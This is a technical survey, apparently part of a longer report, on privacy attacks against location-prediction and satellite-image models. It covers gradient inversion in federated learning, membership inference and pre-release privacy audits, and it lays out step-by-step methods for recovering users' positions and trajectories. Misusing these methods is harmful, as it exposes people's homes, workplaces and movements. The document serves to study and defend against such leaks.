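x̂ = (g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where xᵢ is a position and gᵢ is its contribution to the bias gradient. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, derived this result for a network that predicts phone signal strength from GPS coordinates. They tested an attack based on it using traces from seven devices on a university campus. When one user's phone took a single training step on each week's data, the attacker's guess was less than 30 metres from that week's average position.

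An average position may be somewhere the user never went, but most people spend their time in a few places. Hourly updates let the attacker trace the user's movements, and even weekly updates revealed their home and workplace. Taking several training steps per round made the attack less accurate, though it could still reveal the home and workplace.

Bakopoulou and colleagues then had the phone train on one position from each cluster of nearby positions, less than 1% of the data. The attacker's guess was more than 350 metres from the true average, and the signal predictions were about as accurate as before. This defence has no formal guarantee, and it would help less in a week when the user stayed in one neighbourhood. DP noise at ε = 10 also defeated the attack, but it raised the prediction error from about 5 decibels to about 25.

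Some models leak positions more directly. *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction* (2025) studies a model with a separate obstacle-height parameter for each map cell. The gradients tend to be largest for cells near the user, so the server can find the user by looking for large gradients. A recommender that stores a row of learned numbers for each place could have a similar weakness, because ordinary training may change only the rows for places in the client's history.

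### Following a person from round to round

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, designed an attack called ST-GIA for models that predict where a person will go next. The attacker works as follows:

1. Guess a position. In the first round the guess is random. In later rounds the attacker starts from the position recovered in the previous round, because people move continuously and seldom travel far in a few minutes.
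2. Calculate the gradient that the guess would produce, and measure how far it is from the gradient the client sent.
3. Adjust the guess to reduce that difference. If the new position is off the road network, move it to the nearest road. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 200 times.
4. Average the positions recovered for the same point in different rounds.

In symbols, the attacker looks for an input x′ and an answer y′ that minimise

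‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²,

where x and y are the client's real data and ∇L is the gradient of the model's error.

The tests used 100 users from each of three datasets: New York bus journeys, Foursquare check-ins from Tokyo, and Gowalla check-ins. An attack succeeded if it placed a point within 500 metres of the true position. The table compares ST-GIA with DLG, an earlier attack designed for images and text. Zheng and colleagues describe the Tokyo results as similar but do not give the figures.

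| Training round | New York, ST-GIA | New York, DLG | Gowalla, ST-GIA | Gowalla, DLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 78.1% | 56.2% | 28.1% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 68.7% | 53.1% | 25.2% |
| 30 | 70.9% | 46.4% | 25.0% | 17.3% |
| 50 | 42.5% | 26.9% | 18.7% | 15.3% |

Attacks became less successful over time because the gradients shrink as the model improves, leaving less information to recover. But an attacker who saved the early updates can still use them after training ends.

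The New York figures probably overstate the risk to individuals, since buses keep to fixed routes. The Gowalla figures are more relevant to people's private movements. In either case, a location estimate that is off by up to 500 metres may reveal the neighbourhood someone visited but not which clinic. The paper describes each client's training as a single gradient step, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

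### Adding a language model

*Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024), by the same team, presents ST-GIA+, an extended attack that addresses the decline in later rounds. The attacker gives the positions recovered so far to GPT-3.5, which predicts five likely next locations, and moves the result of the gradient matching to the nearest one. The attacker then discards outlying reconstructions of the trajectory and averages the group that agrees most closely.

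The language model could not help in the first round because it had no earlier positions to work from. By round 50, it had reduced the average error from 1,563 to 959 metres on the New York data and from 1,693 to 1,247 metres on Gowalla. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, possibly because the team used prompts written for the older model. An ordinary predictor trained on the same bus data helped more than one trained on mobile app data, so knowledge of local habits seems to matter more than the type of model.

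The two papers' figures for the first round are hard to reconcile. The second reports an average error of 22 metres for ST-GIA on Gowalla, but in the first, 43.8% of attempts missed by at least 500 metres, which alone would make the average at least 219 metres. The second paper's average may exclude failed attempts or come from easier settings. Its distances are therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how precisely a server could locate someone.

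### The adaptive defence

Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence that changes the client's positions before training. The phone replaces each real position x with a position c, drawn at random from a set that the user has chosen, such as all the locations on a campus. The probability of choosing c is proportional to

e^(−εₜ × d(x, c) / 2),

where d is the distance by road and εₜ is the privacy budget for that round, so nearby positions are the most likely replacements. The defence is adaptive because each round gets a different share of the total budget. The share is e^(−γ) of whatever remains, and γ is higher in rounds when the attack works often and quickly. A smaller budget means more noise.

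The table compares this defence with DP-SGD on the New York data. The success rates come from the ST-GIA paper and the average errors from the ST-GIA+ paper.

| Total ε | Attack success, DP-SGD | Attack success, adaptive | Attacker's error, DP-SGD | Attacker's error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 9% | 4,960 m | 1,586 m |
| 10 | 23% | 23% | 1,523 m | 953 m |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 251 m | 65 m |

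Both defences reduced the attack's success rate well below the 65% that the first paper gives for an undefended model, and by that measure they protected users about equally well. The ST-GIA+ paper states that the adaptive defence usually keeps the attacker's estimate further from the true position, but the paper's figures contradict this. Of the four defences compared, the adaptive one left the attacker with the smallest error at every ε on all three datasets, so it gave the least protection.

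Comparing the defences at the same ε is misleading because the adaptive defence's ε is a rate per unit of distance, as in geo-indistinguishability. It is fairer to compare their accuracy at the same attack success rate. Both papers report that, on this comparison, the adaptive defence gave the most accurate predictions and DP-SGD usually gave the least accurate, though they show this only in graphs.

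The budget rule may also work against its purpose. If γ is between 0 and 1, the first round receives at least 37% of the budget, compared with 2% if the phone divided it equally over 50 rounds. The phone would then add far less noise in the first round, when the attack is strongest, than it would under an equal division.

### Larger batches, images and dishonest servers

Gradient inversion becomes harder when each update combines more data. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on photographs and faces. Reconstructions were worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and better-trained models. They were also poor when clients trained for one or more full passes before sending an update, even if the server knew the clients' exact training settings.

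They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, a limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values in each image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains about 150,000 values, and a position contains only two. Agencies that share updates from large satellite images may therefore be less exposed to this kind of attack than phone users who share updates from a few positions.

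A server that breaks the rules can reconstruct training images much better than one that follows them. In one attack, the server adds a layer to the model that sorts images by a property such as brightness, which lets it separate most of them by subtraction and division. With batches of 64 photographs, this attack recovered at least 60 exactly. Guo, Wang and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the altered model, but clients have to check for it. The researchers recommend that check, along with large batches and several local training steps.

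These precautions are based on the attacks known at the time. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that newer attacks can recover large batches and combine leaks from many rounds.

### What secure aggregation hides

Having many participants gives little protection if the server receives each update separately. When Bakopoulou and colleagues added a large group of London users to training, the attack on their target became slightly more accurate. *Secure aggregation* addresses this weakness by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

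In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 10, and B and C share 25. A sends 2 + 40 + 10 = 52, B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, and C sends −1 − 10 − 25 = −36. The three messages add up to 6, the correct total, but none of them reveals an individual update.

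If 100 phones each trained on one position, the division described above would give the server only a weighted average of all 100 positions, which would prevent the simplest attack. But if visiting a place changes that place's row in the model, and only one client visited a remote clinic, the server could still tell from the sum that someone went there.

The sum can also reveal whether a particular client's data contributed to it. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that secure aggregation gives only weak protection against membership inference, even in a single round. This is because an update contains a very large number of values. For example, a server might receive the sum of 100 equally large updates, each with a million values and pointing in an unrelated direction. If the server can calculate one person's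 likely update, it can compare that update with the sum. The match would score about 1 if the update was included and about 0 if it was not, with random variation of only 0.01. Real updates are more alike than these, but other people's updates are still a poor substitute for deliberately added noise.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that a server that follows the protocol can often still link confidential information to a particular client. In an attack described in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), a malicious server sends different versions of the model to different clients so that the combined update reveals the target client's update. The attack works however many clients take part, but clients could detect it by checking that they all received the same model.

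The clearest measurement comes from medicine, where *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) reports that secure aggregation reduced the AUC of a membership attack from 0.906 to 0.609. The remaining leak came from the combined result, which secure aggregation doesn't protect. For the same reason, secure aggregation would not stop an attacker from querying a finished place recommender, as Cai and colleagues did.

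Adding noise can protect the total as well. Bagdasaryan, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sparse Federated Analytics*, combined secure aggregation with differential privacy to make heatmaps from the locations of millions of simulated phone users. Their method protects the data before the service provider sees it, and in tests on public location datasets it produced accurate maps of whole metropolitan areas. A heatmap contains only counts, so these tests do not show how well a next-place predictor would work with the same protection.

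### Membership tests on aerial and satellite images

In January 2026, Duong and colleagues tested whether federated training makes image classifiers leak less through their outputs. They used two public collections of aerial scenes, UC-Merced (2,100 images in 21 categories) and AID (10,000 images in 30 categories). They took 70% of each collection and randomly divided those images into members and non-members 32 times. They trained one model on the members from each division, then attacked each model with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), using the other 31 as shadow models.

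They compared eight ways of training, with 10 clients for UC-Merced and 20 for AID. The two extremes were training a single model on all the clients' images together and training each client alone. FedAvg and FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the shared weights, fall between them. The other four methods share *features*, the lists of numbers that a network uses to summarise images. FedFT and FedProxFT share only an average for each category, while FedFFT and FedMFT share both features and weights.

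| Training method | UC-Merced accuracy | LiRA AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | AID accuracy | LiRA AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 97.1% | 0.785 | 8.71% | 93.4% | 0.689 | 7.12% |
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 0.695 | 7.55% | 84.4% | 0.600 | 6.30% |
| FedProx | 88.5% | 0.703 | 7.01% | 85.0% | 0.609 | 6.16% |
| FedFT | 90.3% | 0.653 | 6.53% | 74.6% | 0.580 | 5.90% |
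| FedProxFT | 89.2% | 0.641 | 6.80% | 75.4% | 0.583 | 6.16% |
| FedFFT | 92.5% | 0.626 | 6.53% | 87.2% | 0.597 | 6.34% |
| FedMFT | 93.8% | 0.649 | 6.60% | 86.0% | 0.611 | 6.17% |
| Isolated clients | 79.1% | 0.565 | 5.71% | 71.2% | 0.542 | 5.26% |

On UC-Merced, FedAvg and isolated training protected the average image more than the most exposed images. Compared with training on pooled data, FedAvg reduced the attacker's AUC advantage over guessing by about a third, and isolated training reduced it by more than three-quarters. But the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell by only 13% with FedAvg and 34% with isolated training. At that threshold, a flag from the attack would still multiply the odds of membership by 57 for isolated clients, compared with 87 for pooled data.

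FedAvg also lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on UC-Merced and nine on AID. Duong and colleagues conclude that privacy falls as accuracy rises, but their results include exceptions, such as FedFFT on UC-Merced, which was more accurate than FedAvg and less vulnerable to LiRA. They recommend FedProxFT to clients who want privacy and little communication, though on AID it was only about four points more accurate than clients training alone.

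Small differences between the methods may be due to chance. If each split of UC-Merced was equal, there were about 735 non-members, and 0.1% of 735 is less than one image. The result for isolated clients is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear from the paper whether each client's model was tested on that client's images or on everyone's. If it was tested on everyone's, nine-tenths of the supposed members would be images the model had never seen, which would make isolation look safer than it is. But that would normally limit the AUC to about 0.55, slightly below the reported 0.565. In the medical study, smaller groups leaked more, and the AUC without secure aggregation rose from 0.61 with 130 donors per site to 0.98 with 20.

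The attacks used only the finished models' outputs, so the study did not test what a server could learn from the shared weights or features. This omission matters most for FedFFT, in which clients send the features of individual images. Even category averages may give little privacy when a client has only three or four images in a category, as would be the case for UC-Merced if the data were divided equally.

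### What membership means for an image

Membership in a training set usually reveals something about a person when the record is a trajectory, but for a satellite image it may reveal that someone was watching a site. If a foreign government learns that an image of one of its depots was in a military classifier's training data, it knows that the site had attracted attention, and perhaps on which date. It could then move equipment or improve its camouflage. The training label could add to the harm if it showed that analysts had recognised a disguised building.

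The attacker needs an image to test. If a commercial provider has sold the image to several customers, the attacker can buy a copy. An image from a secret satellite would be much harder to obtain. The attacker could use their own photograph of the site, but that would test whether the model had learned from other images of the same place. Duong and colleagues tested only exact images. A site that appears in hundreds of training images could be easier to detect than any one of those images.

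The public scene collections used as a substitute for restricted imagery cover common types of land use, whereas a restricted collection might contain a few examples of a rare installation, photographed repeatedly. Rare examples were among the easiest to detect in other kinds of data, so the published rates could understate the risk to such sites. However, a model trained on far more images than UC-Merced contains might leak less about each one.

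Staff at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military and intelligence services, have studied membership inference, but on everyday photographs. Felps, Schwickerath and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Aggregation for Point-based Generalized Membership Inference Attacks*, built a separate attack for each of 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark and tested it on 100 models. An older attack guessed membership correctly at least 90% of the time for 61 images. One version of the new attack did so for 743, although its average AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.608 compared with 0.591. The shadow models did not need the same design or as much training data as the target.

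A search of research preprints found no membership tests on geospatial foundation models. The closest result was *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* (2024), which studies general image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Prithvi-100M, the satellite model from IBM and NASA, was trained in a similar way. Standard membership attacks do not transfer easily to such models because they were designed mainly for models that assign labels or generate data. An attacker might instead measure how accurately the model fills in the hidden parts of a particular image. Developers of foundation models trained on restricted imagery therefore have no published test of a comparable model to help them estimate how much theirs might leak.

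## Privacy audits that measure memorisation before release

In a privacy audit, someone with access to the training data, and often to the training process, attacks a model before its release and measures how much it leaks. The auditor may check a claim of differential privacy (DP) or measure a model with no such guarantee. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists simple coding errors and wrong parameter settings among the reasons a model may leak more than its developer claims.

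An audit can only establish a minimum for how much a model leaks, because a better attack might reveal more. A differential privacy proof establishes a maximum. If an audit finds more leakage than the proof allows, either the proof or the code is wrong.

### From error rates to epsilon

An auditor who has measured an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) can rearrange the DP limit on attacks to estimate ε:

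ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The attack in the earlier example identified 8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so ε must be at least ln 80, or about 4.4, if δ is negligible. A claim that this model has an ε of 2 would therefore be wrong.

That calculation treats the measured rates as exact. In a test on 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm, and another test could easily produce three or four. A careful auditor therefore uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. The table shows how this changes the result for the same attack, assuming independent trials.

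| Members tested (and as many non-members) | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Lower bound on ε from the raw rates | Lower bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the best one has to allow for that too, which lowers the bound further.

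The members and non-members must also differ only in whether the model trained on them, which is easiest to ensure by choosing them at random. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of language models that broke this rule by taking non-members from web pages published after training ended. An attack could then do well just by recognising newer text. An audit that compared last year's taxi trips with this year's would have the same flaw, because roadworks or a new station could reveal which year a trip came from.

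### Planted records and single training runs

Differential privacy (DP) is meant to protect even the most exposed record, so an auditor testing a DP claim needs a record that affects the model as much as possible. Many auditors create one, called a canary, and add it to the training data. In the traditional audit, they train the model many times, with the canary in about half the runs, and count how often an attack correctly tells whether the canary was included.

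Privacy audits that train a new model for each trial can take thousands of training runs, as Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues note in *Detectability without Interference* (2026). An auditor who trained 1,000 models and guessed correctly every time whether a particular record was in the training data could still prove only that the privacy-loss parameter ε was at least about 4.9, because 1,000 trials cannot rule out a small error rate.

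In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit a model with a single training run:

1. Create many canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once on the real data and the chosen canaries.
3. Score every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
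5. Count the correct guesses and calculate the smallest ε that could plausibly explain them.

If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. An auditor who gets 90 out of 100 right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

In a later version of the audit by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, the auditor arranges the canaries in sets, plants one from each set, and guesses which one was planted. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that this version gives better estimates.

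The main weakness of single-run audits is that canaries interfere with each other. If two invented commuters both use the same remote station, training on one also makes the model better at predicting the other, so the auditor may wrongly guess that both were included. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify this interference as the key barrier to accurate results. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) adds that training must draw on at least as many independent sources of noise as there are canaries. DP-SGD adds separate noise to every weight, so a large neural network trained with it can meet that condition, but a model with a few dozen parameters may not.

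Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by designing better canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts every pixel of its canary images to make them easier to detect. Dagréou and colleagues also make their canaries as unlike each other as possible. Their method produced higher estimates of leakage than earlier methods and needed up to 100 times less computation to design the canaries.

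### How well single-run audits catch mistakes

Agrawal and colleagues found a way to get more information from each canary. Each canary affects only one of the model's weights, and the auditor, who sees every noisy update during training, adds up the changes to that weight over the whole run. Their method fits one bell curve to the totals for included canaries and another to the totals for excluded ones, then calculates ε from the two curves. Earlier methods turned each total into a yes-or-no guess about whether the canary was included.

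Researchers trained an image classifier with 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, then repeated the training with three deliberate mistakes modelled on documented ones. The table shows the lower bound on ε that each method gave, with 95% confidence, and a bound above 8 reveals the mistake.

| Training run | True ε | Steinke's method | Mahloujifar's method | Agrawal's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
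| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate used in the accounting | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Steinke's method missed all three mistakes, including one that raised ε to 22. A developer using it could have obtained a bound of 5.5 and wrongly taken that as support for the claimed ε of 8. The new method caught all three, but it relies on the totals following bell curves, an assumption the older methods do not need. It also requires access to the training process, so a customer who receives only the finished model cannot use it.

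Agrawal and colleagues and Dagréou and colleagues both tested their methods on image models. The first approach should still carry over to location models trained with DP-SGD, because it checks the noise rather than the data. It might have helped Cai and colleagues, whose noise formula did not account for repeated rounds of training. The canary has to match the unit of privacy. To check a person-level guarantee, the auditor would have to plant invented people with many trajectories each, since a single invented trip tests only trajectory-level protection.

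This kind of audit can show that the noise is too weak. It does not show which customers' movements a model has memorised, and it reveals little about the many location models that have no DP guarantee.

### Why canaries fit movement data badly

Kouam and colleagues designed an audit for those models and presented it at a computer security conference in The Hague in November 2026. They started from *exposure*, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and others had introduced in 2019 for models of text. To measure it, a tester adds a sentence containing a random number to the training data, trains the model, and checks how highly the model ranks that number among all others of the same length. A random number doesn't help a model learn a language, so a high rank is clear evidence of memorisation.

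Kouam and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for movement data. A commute from a certain suburb to a certain office is private, but it is also what a next-place predictor is supposed to learn from, so a high probability for it could reflect either memorisation or good prediction. Alternatives to compare it with are also harder to find, because a random list of places would have the person jumping across the city every half hour, and any reasonable model would give it a low probability. A planted secret also gives only one score for the whole model, but every trajectory in the training data belongs to someone who could be harmed.

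They therefore compare each real training trajectory with realistic trajectories that the model has not seen.

### Three kinds of memorisation

The audit covers next-place predictors trained on three public datasets: phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen, and YJMob100K, which contains GPS traces from a Japanese city. Each trajectory lasts three days and gives a position for every half hour. For each type of memorisation, Kouam and colleagues decide what a model may reasonably learn and look for trajectories that match in that respect but differ in the private details.

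For *locations*, the model may learn displacements, meaning how far and in which direction someone moves in each half hour, but it should not learn where they are. Two people who travel six kilometres east at 8 am and return at 6 pm have the same displacements even if they live in different suburbs.

For home–work pairs, the model may learn where someone lives and how far they usually travel during the day, but not which workplace goes with that home. The researchers also test the reverse, starting from the workplace.

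For *segments*, the model may learn the trajectory as a whole but should not strongly favour one exact sequence within a four-hour window over the alternatives. These replace the window with the same person's movements at the same time on another day, the same places in a different order, or one place repeated throughout.

For locations and home–work pairs, the researchers group all the trajectories into 2,000 clusters by similarity. They train the model on the trajectory at the centre of each cluster and use the others as its *reference set*. If a cluster has too few, they add trajectories from neighbouring clusters to reach 100. For segments, they make 300 altered versions of each trajectory.

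### Two measures, not three

The model gives a likelihood to the training trajectory and to every trajectory in its reference set R. Kouam and colleagues rank the training trajectory among them, with 1 as the most likely, and calculate three scores:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

preference = rank / |R|

magnitude = L(training trajectory) − the average L over the reference set,

where |R| is the number of reference trajectories and L is the negative log-perplexity, a logarithmic measure of how well the model predicts a trajectory. A trajectory that ranks 5th against 100 references has a preference of 0.05 and an exposure of about 4.3. Low preference means strong memorisation, as do high exposure and high magnitude.

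In Kouam and colleagues' formulas, exposure equals −log₂(preference). The two are the same measurement on different scales, so agreement between them is not additional evidence. Kouam and colleagues present exposure, preference and magnitude as three complementary measures, but only magnitude is separate from the other two. They also say that preference, unlike exposure, can be compared between people whose reference sets differ in size, but set size affects both in the same way. With 100 references, preference cannot fall below 0.01 and exposure cannot exceed 6.6, whereas the largest reference set, with 144,891 trajectories, allows far more extreme values of both.

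### How much the models memorised

The main results come from a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) that takes 24 hours of history as input. The table gives its scores for memorised locations. If training had no effect and each audited trajectory were a random member of its cluster, the model would rank about 10% of the trajectories in the top tenth of their reference sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy of first prediction | Trajectories in the most-preferred tenth | Trajectories with positive magnitude | Median exposure |
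|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 89.7% | 67% | 99.4% | 4.19 |
| Shanghai | 73.2% | 21.8% | 87.1% | 1.79 |
| YJMob100K | 18.2% | 88.9% | 99.95% | 5.64 |

The model's bias toward its training trajectories was strong in the Shenzhen and YJMob100K data and weaker in the Shanghai data. Error on held-out data fell throughout training, so the researchers saw no sign of ordinary overfitting.

Results in Shenzhen varied by type of memorisation. For locations, 80% of trajectories had a preference score below 0.2. Scores for home–work pairs were more evenly spread. Segment scores mostly lay between 0.6 and 1, meaning that the model usually gave the altered versions a higher likelihood than the real one.

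The segment result may reflect the choice of alternatives more than memorisation. Staying in one place for four hours is very easy to predict, so a model could assign that alternative a higher probability than the real segment even if it had memorised the real one. Reordering the visits can produce an unlikely route, and the reordered alternatives gave the strongest signs of memorisation.

### Differences between models

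Kouam and colleagues compared seven predictors on the Shenzhen data. The table lists them from most to least memorisation of locations.

| Predictor | Accuracy of first prediction | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-Flashback | 32.0% | 0.05 |
| LSTM with 72 hours of history | 90.0% | 0.07 |
| LSTM with 24 hours of history | 89.7% | 0.10 |
| DeepMove, averaging a person's history | 92.4% | 0.22 |
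| Markov chain | 91.3% | 0.25 |
| DeepMove, attending to the last 48 hours | 92.7% | 0.28 |
| LSTPM | 86.5% | 0.32 |

The most accurate predictor had one of the lowest levels of memorisation, so developers may be able to reduce leakage without losing accuracy by choosing a different design. Making the model smaller did not help, as Graph-Flashback represents each place with only ten numbers yet had the strongest preference for its training data. The average magnitude of that preference was 469, compared with 0.74 for the 24-hour LSTM, but the scores varied so widely that the high average probably comes from a few references to which the model assigned almost no probability.

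LSTPM memorised least in this study, but it revealed more users' favourite places than the other recommenders Cai and colleagues attacked. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so neither ranking reliably shows which design leaks least in general.

Kouam and colleagues also planted a canary in each model, a trajectory of random places, and ranked it against 10,000 others. The canary scores did not match the scores for real trajectories. For LSTPM, the canary scored near the bottom of the range for real people, and for the 24-hour LSTM it scored well above most of them. Each model had only one canary, and a different random trajectory might have scored differently, so this is weak evidence about exactly how canary scores relate to real ones. The results do show that a developer could get a reassuring canary score from a model that ranks many of its users' real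 trajectories very highly.

### Other explanations for a high score

The choice of cluster centres makes these percentages hard to interpret. The trajectory at the centre of a cluster is the most typical one, so it may be easier to predict than the unusual ones at the edge, even for a model that never trained on it. Training another model on different trajectories and scoring the same centres would test this, but the full version of the paper, including its appendices, reports no such control. The right comparison for Shenzhen's 67% could therefore be 10% or considerably higher.

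For the same reason, the scores do not provide a valid estimate of ε. Treating 67% as a true-positive rate and 10% as a false-positive rate would give ln 6.7, or about 1.9, but the formula requires members and non-members chosen at random. Picking a random trajectory from each cluster, instead of the central one, would solve this problem without extra work.

The small training sets probably raised the scores too. Each model was trained on only 2,000 trajectories, although YJMob100K has over 300,000 and more than 30,000 places. Many of those places were probably missing from each training set, so any reference trajectory that visited them would score badly. This is a real leak because it reveals which places were in the training data, but a company that trained on all its users' movements would leave out far fewer places.

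The researchers also filled gaps in the data with a person's inferred home at night and their inferred workplace during working hours. This makes people's routines look more regular than they do in the raw records, especially at the two places that the home–work test examines.

Memorisation reportedly goes with worse predictions for other people, but this is partly a result of how memorisation is measured. Its magnitude is the gap between how well the model predicts a training trajectory and how well it predicts that trajectory's references, so it rises whenever the model predicts the references badly.

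These problems cast more doubt on how much the models memorised than on whether they memorised at all. Cai and colleagues supplied the missing control by using shadow models trained without the target record, and found that next-place recommenders leak information about their training data. Kouam and colleagues' method needs no shadow models and takes much less computation. Building the reference sets took about six to 70 minutes for each dataset and type of memorisation.

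### Whether memorised trajectories are easier to extract

Kouam and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of someone's three-day trajectory and used the 24-hour LSTM to reconstruct the rest. They measured how highly the model ranked the true continuation. In a second test, the attacker knew only the person's home and tried to find their workplace.

In Shanghai, trajectories with higher magnitude were easier to recover in both tests. The link was weaker elsewhere. In Shenzhen, the results for strongly and weakly memorised trajectories overlapped considerably, and in some of the home-to-work tests outside Shanghai they were almost indistinguishable. Shanghai also had the least memorisation overall, so a high average score for a model does not mean that its scores for individual trajectories will predict whose movements an attacker can extract.

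The tests produce ranks, not the share of people whose route or workplace an attacker would find, so their results are not directly comparable with Cai and colleagues' extraction rates.

The researchers suggest that developers could add more noise or stronger regularisation for the people whose trajectories a model tends to memorise. They did not test this or any other defence. They also audited only models they had trained themselves on public data, so the audit has not yet shown what a commercial predictor has memorised.

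### Routine movers or outliers

Kouam and colleagues found that models memorise people with regular habits most. In Shenzhen, people who often returned to the same places and stayed there for long periods scored highest, and those who kept exploring new places scored lowest. Stationary and repetitive people also scored highest in the other two datasets. Cai and colleagues, however, had concluded that outliers are most at risk. Developers need to know which finding to follow if they want to protect the most exposed users first.

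The conflict is smaller than it looks, because two of Cai and colleagues' four attacks worked best on people who visited few different places, and those people probably have a routine.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the studies measure exposure. Kouam and colleagues compare one person's trajectory with other people's under the same model. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Cai and colleagues adapted, compares the same trajectory under models that did and did not train on it. For example, a commuter's next place might get an average probability of 92% from a model trained on their data and 90% from one that wasn't. The commuter could rank near the top of their reference set, but LiRA would find almost no evidence of membership. For someone with unusual habits, the figures might be 20% and 2%. LiRA would easily detect that person's membership, although they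 might rank below more predictable people. Kouam and colleagues' scores therefore mix memorisation with predictability, which is higher for people with regular habits.

The data also differ. Check-ins record occasional visits to named places, while the phone and GPS data give a position every half hour, so a daily routine appears in them many times. Kouam and colleagues also required at least five days of fairly complete data from each person, which excludes people with sparse records. Cai and colleagues found such people among the easiest to detect.

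Chance partly determines which individuals an attack finds. Wang and colleagues ran seven membership attacks on models of images and tabular data, repeating each with new random seeds. At a false-positive rate of 10%, two runs of the same attack shared, on average, fewer than 40% of the members that either run found, except for one attack that involves no randomness. Different attacks overlapped even less in the members they found consistently. But this random variation should mostly average out over thousands of trajectories, so it can't explain why one study found people with routine movements most exposed and the other found outliers most exposed.

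Regularity and rarity can also occur together. A night-shift worker who goes to the same isolated warehouse every day gives the model many examples of a pattern that nobody else shares. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that both traits could help an attacker who had access only to published counts. In their discussion, Kouam and colleagues identify both highly regular and highly unique people as at risk, and their strongest scores came from YJMob100K, the dataset with the most varied movements.

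People who repeatedly visit places that few others go to are therefore probably the most exposed, but neither study tested this directly. Researchers could test it by running LiRA and the reference-set audit on the same models and grouping people by both how regular their movements are and how rarely others visit the same places. Until then, an audit should examine both people with regular routines and people who visit uncommon places.

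### What a usable audit report should state

Many published privacy checks give too little information to be useful. *Beyond Trajectory Statistics* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial movements, tested membership inference on 134 members and 134 non-members. The attacks were right slightly more than half the time, and the paper concludes that there was no evidence of severe exposure under this test. But one false alarm among 134 non-members is a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so the test could not measure how well the attacks work at a rate of 0.1%.

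Readers can judge an audit for themselves if the report gives the following details:

- The exact model and training data tested, and whether the developer changed either of them afterwards. Retraining on new trajectories can expose people whom the audit did not cover.
- Who ran the audit and what they could see: only the model's answers, its weights, or every update during training.
- The unit tested, whether one visit, one trajectory or everything from one person, and how this compares with the unit in any DP guarantee.
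- How the auditor chose members and non-members, and how many of each. Ten thousand non-members would produce about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.
- The attacks used and the number of repeats. Combining four attacks over several runs raised Wang and colleagues' true-positive rate on one image benchmark from 1.0% to 5.6%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One of the four took only five minutes of computing time per run, compared with nearly ten hours for LiRA.
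- The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, with its margin of error, for the whole dataset and separately for people with regular habits and people with rare ones.
- For a DP claim, the claimed ε and δ next to the audited lower bound and its confidence level. The report should also give the bound that the same method obtains when the auditor deliberately weakens the noise, since a method that misses a known mistake offers little reassurance about unknown ones.
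- For a score based on ranks or distances, the score that the same records receive from a model that never trained on them.
- The results before and after each defence, using attacks adapted to that defence, along with the loss of accuracy.

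## Recorded leaks of weights and what an attacker gains from them

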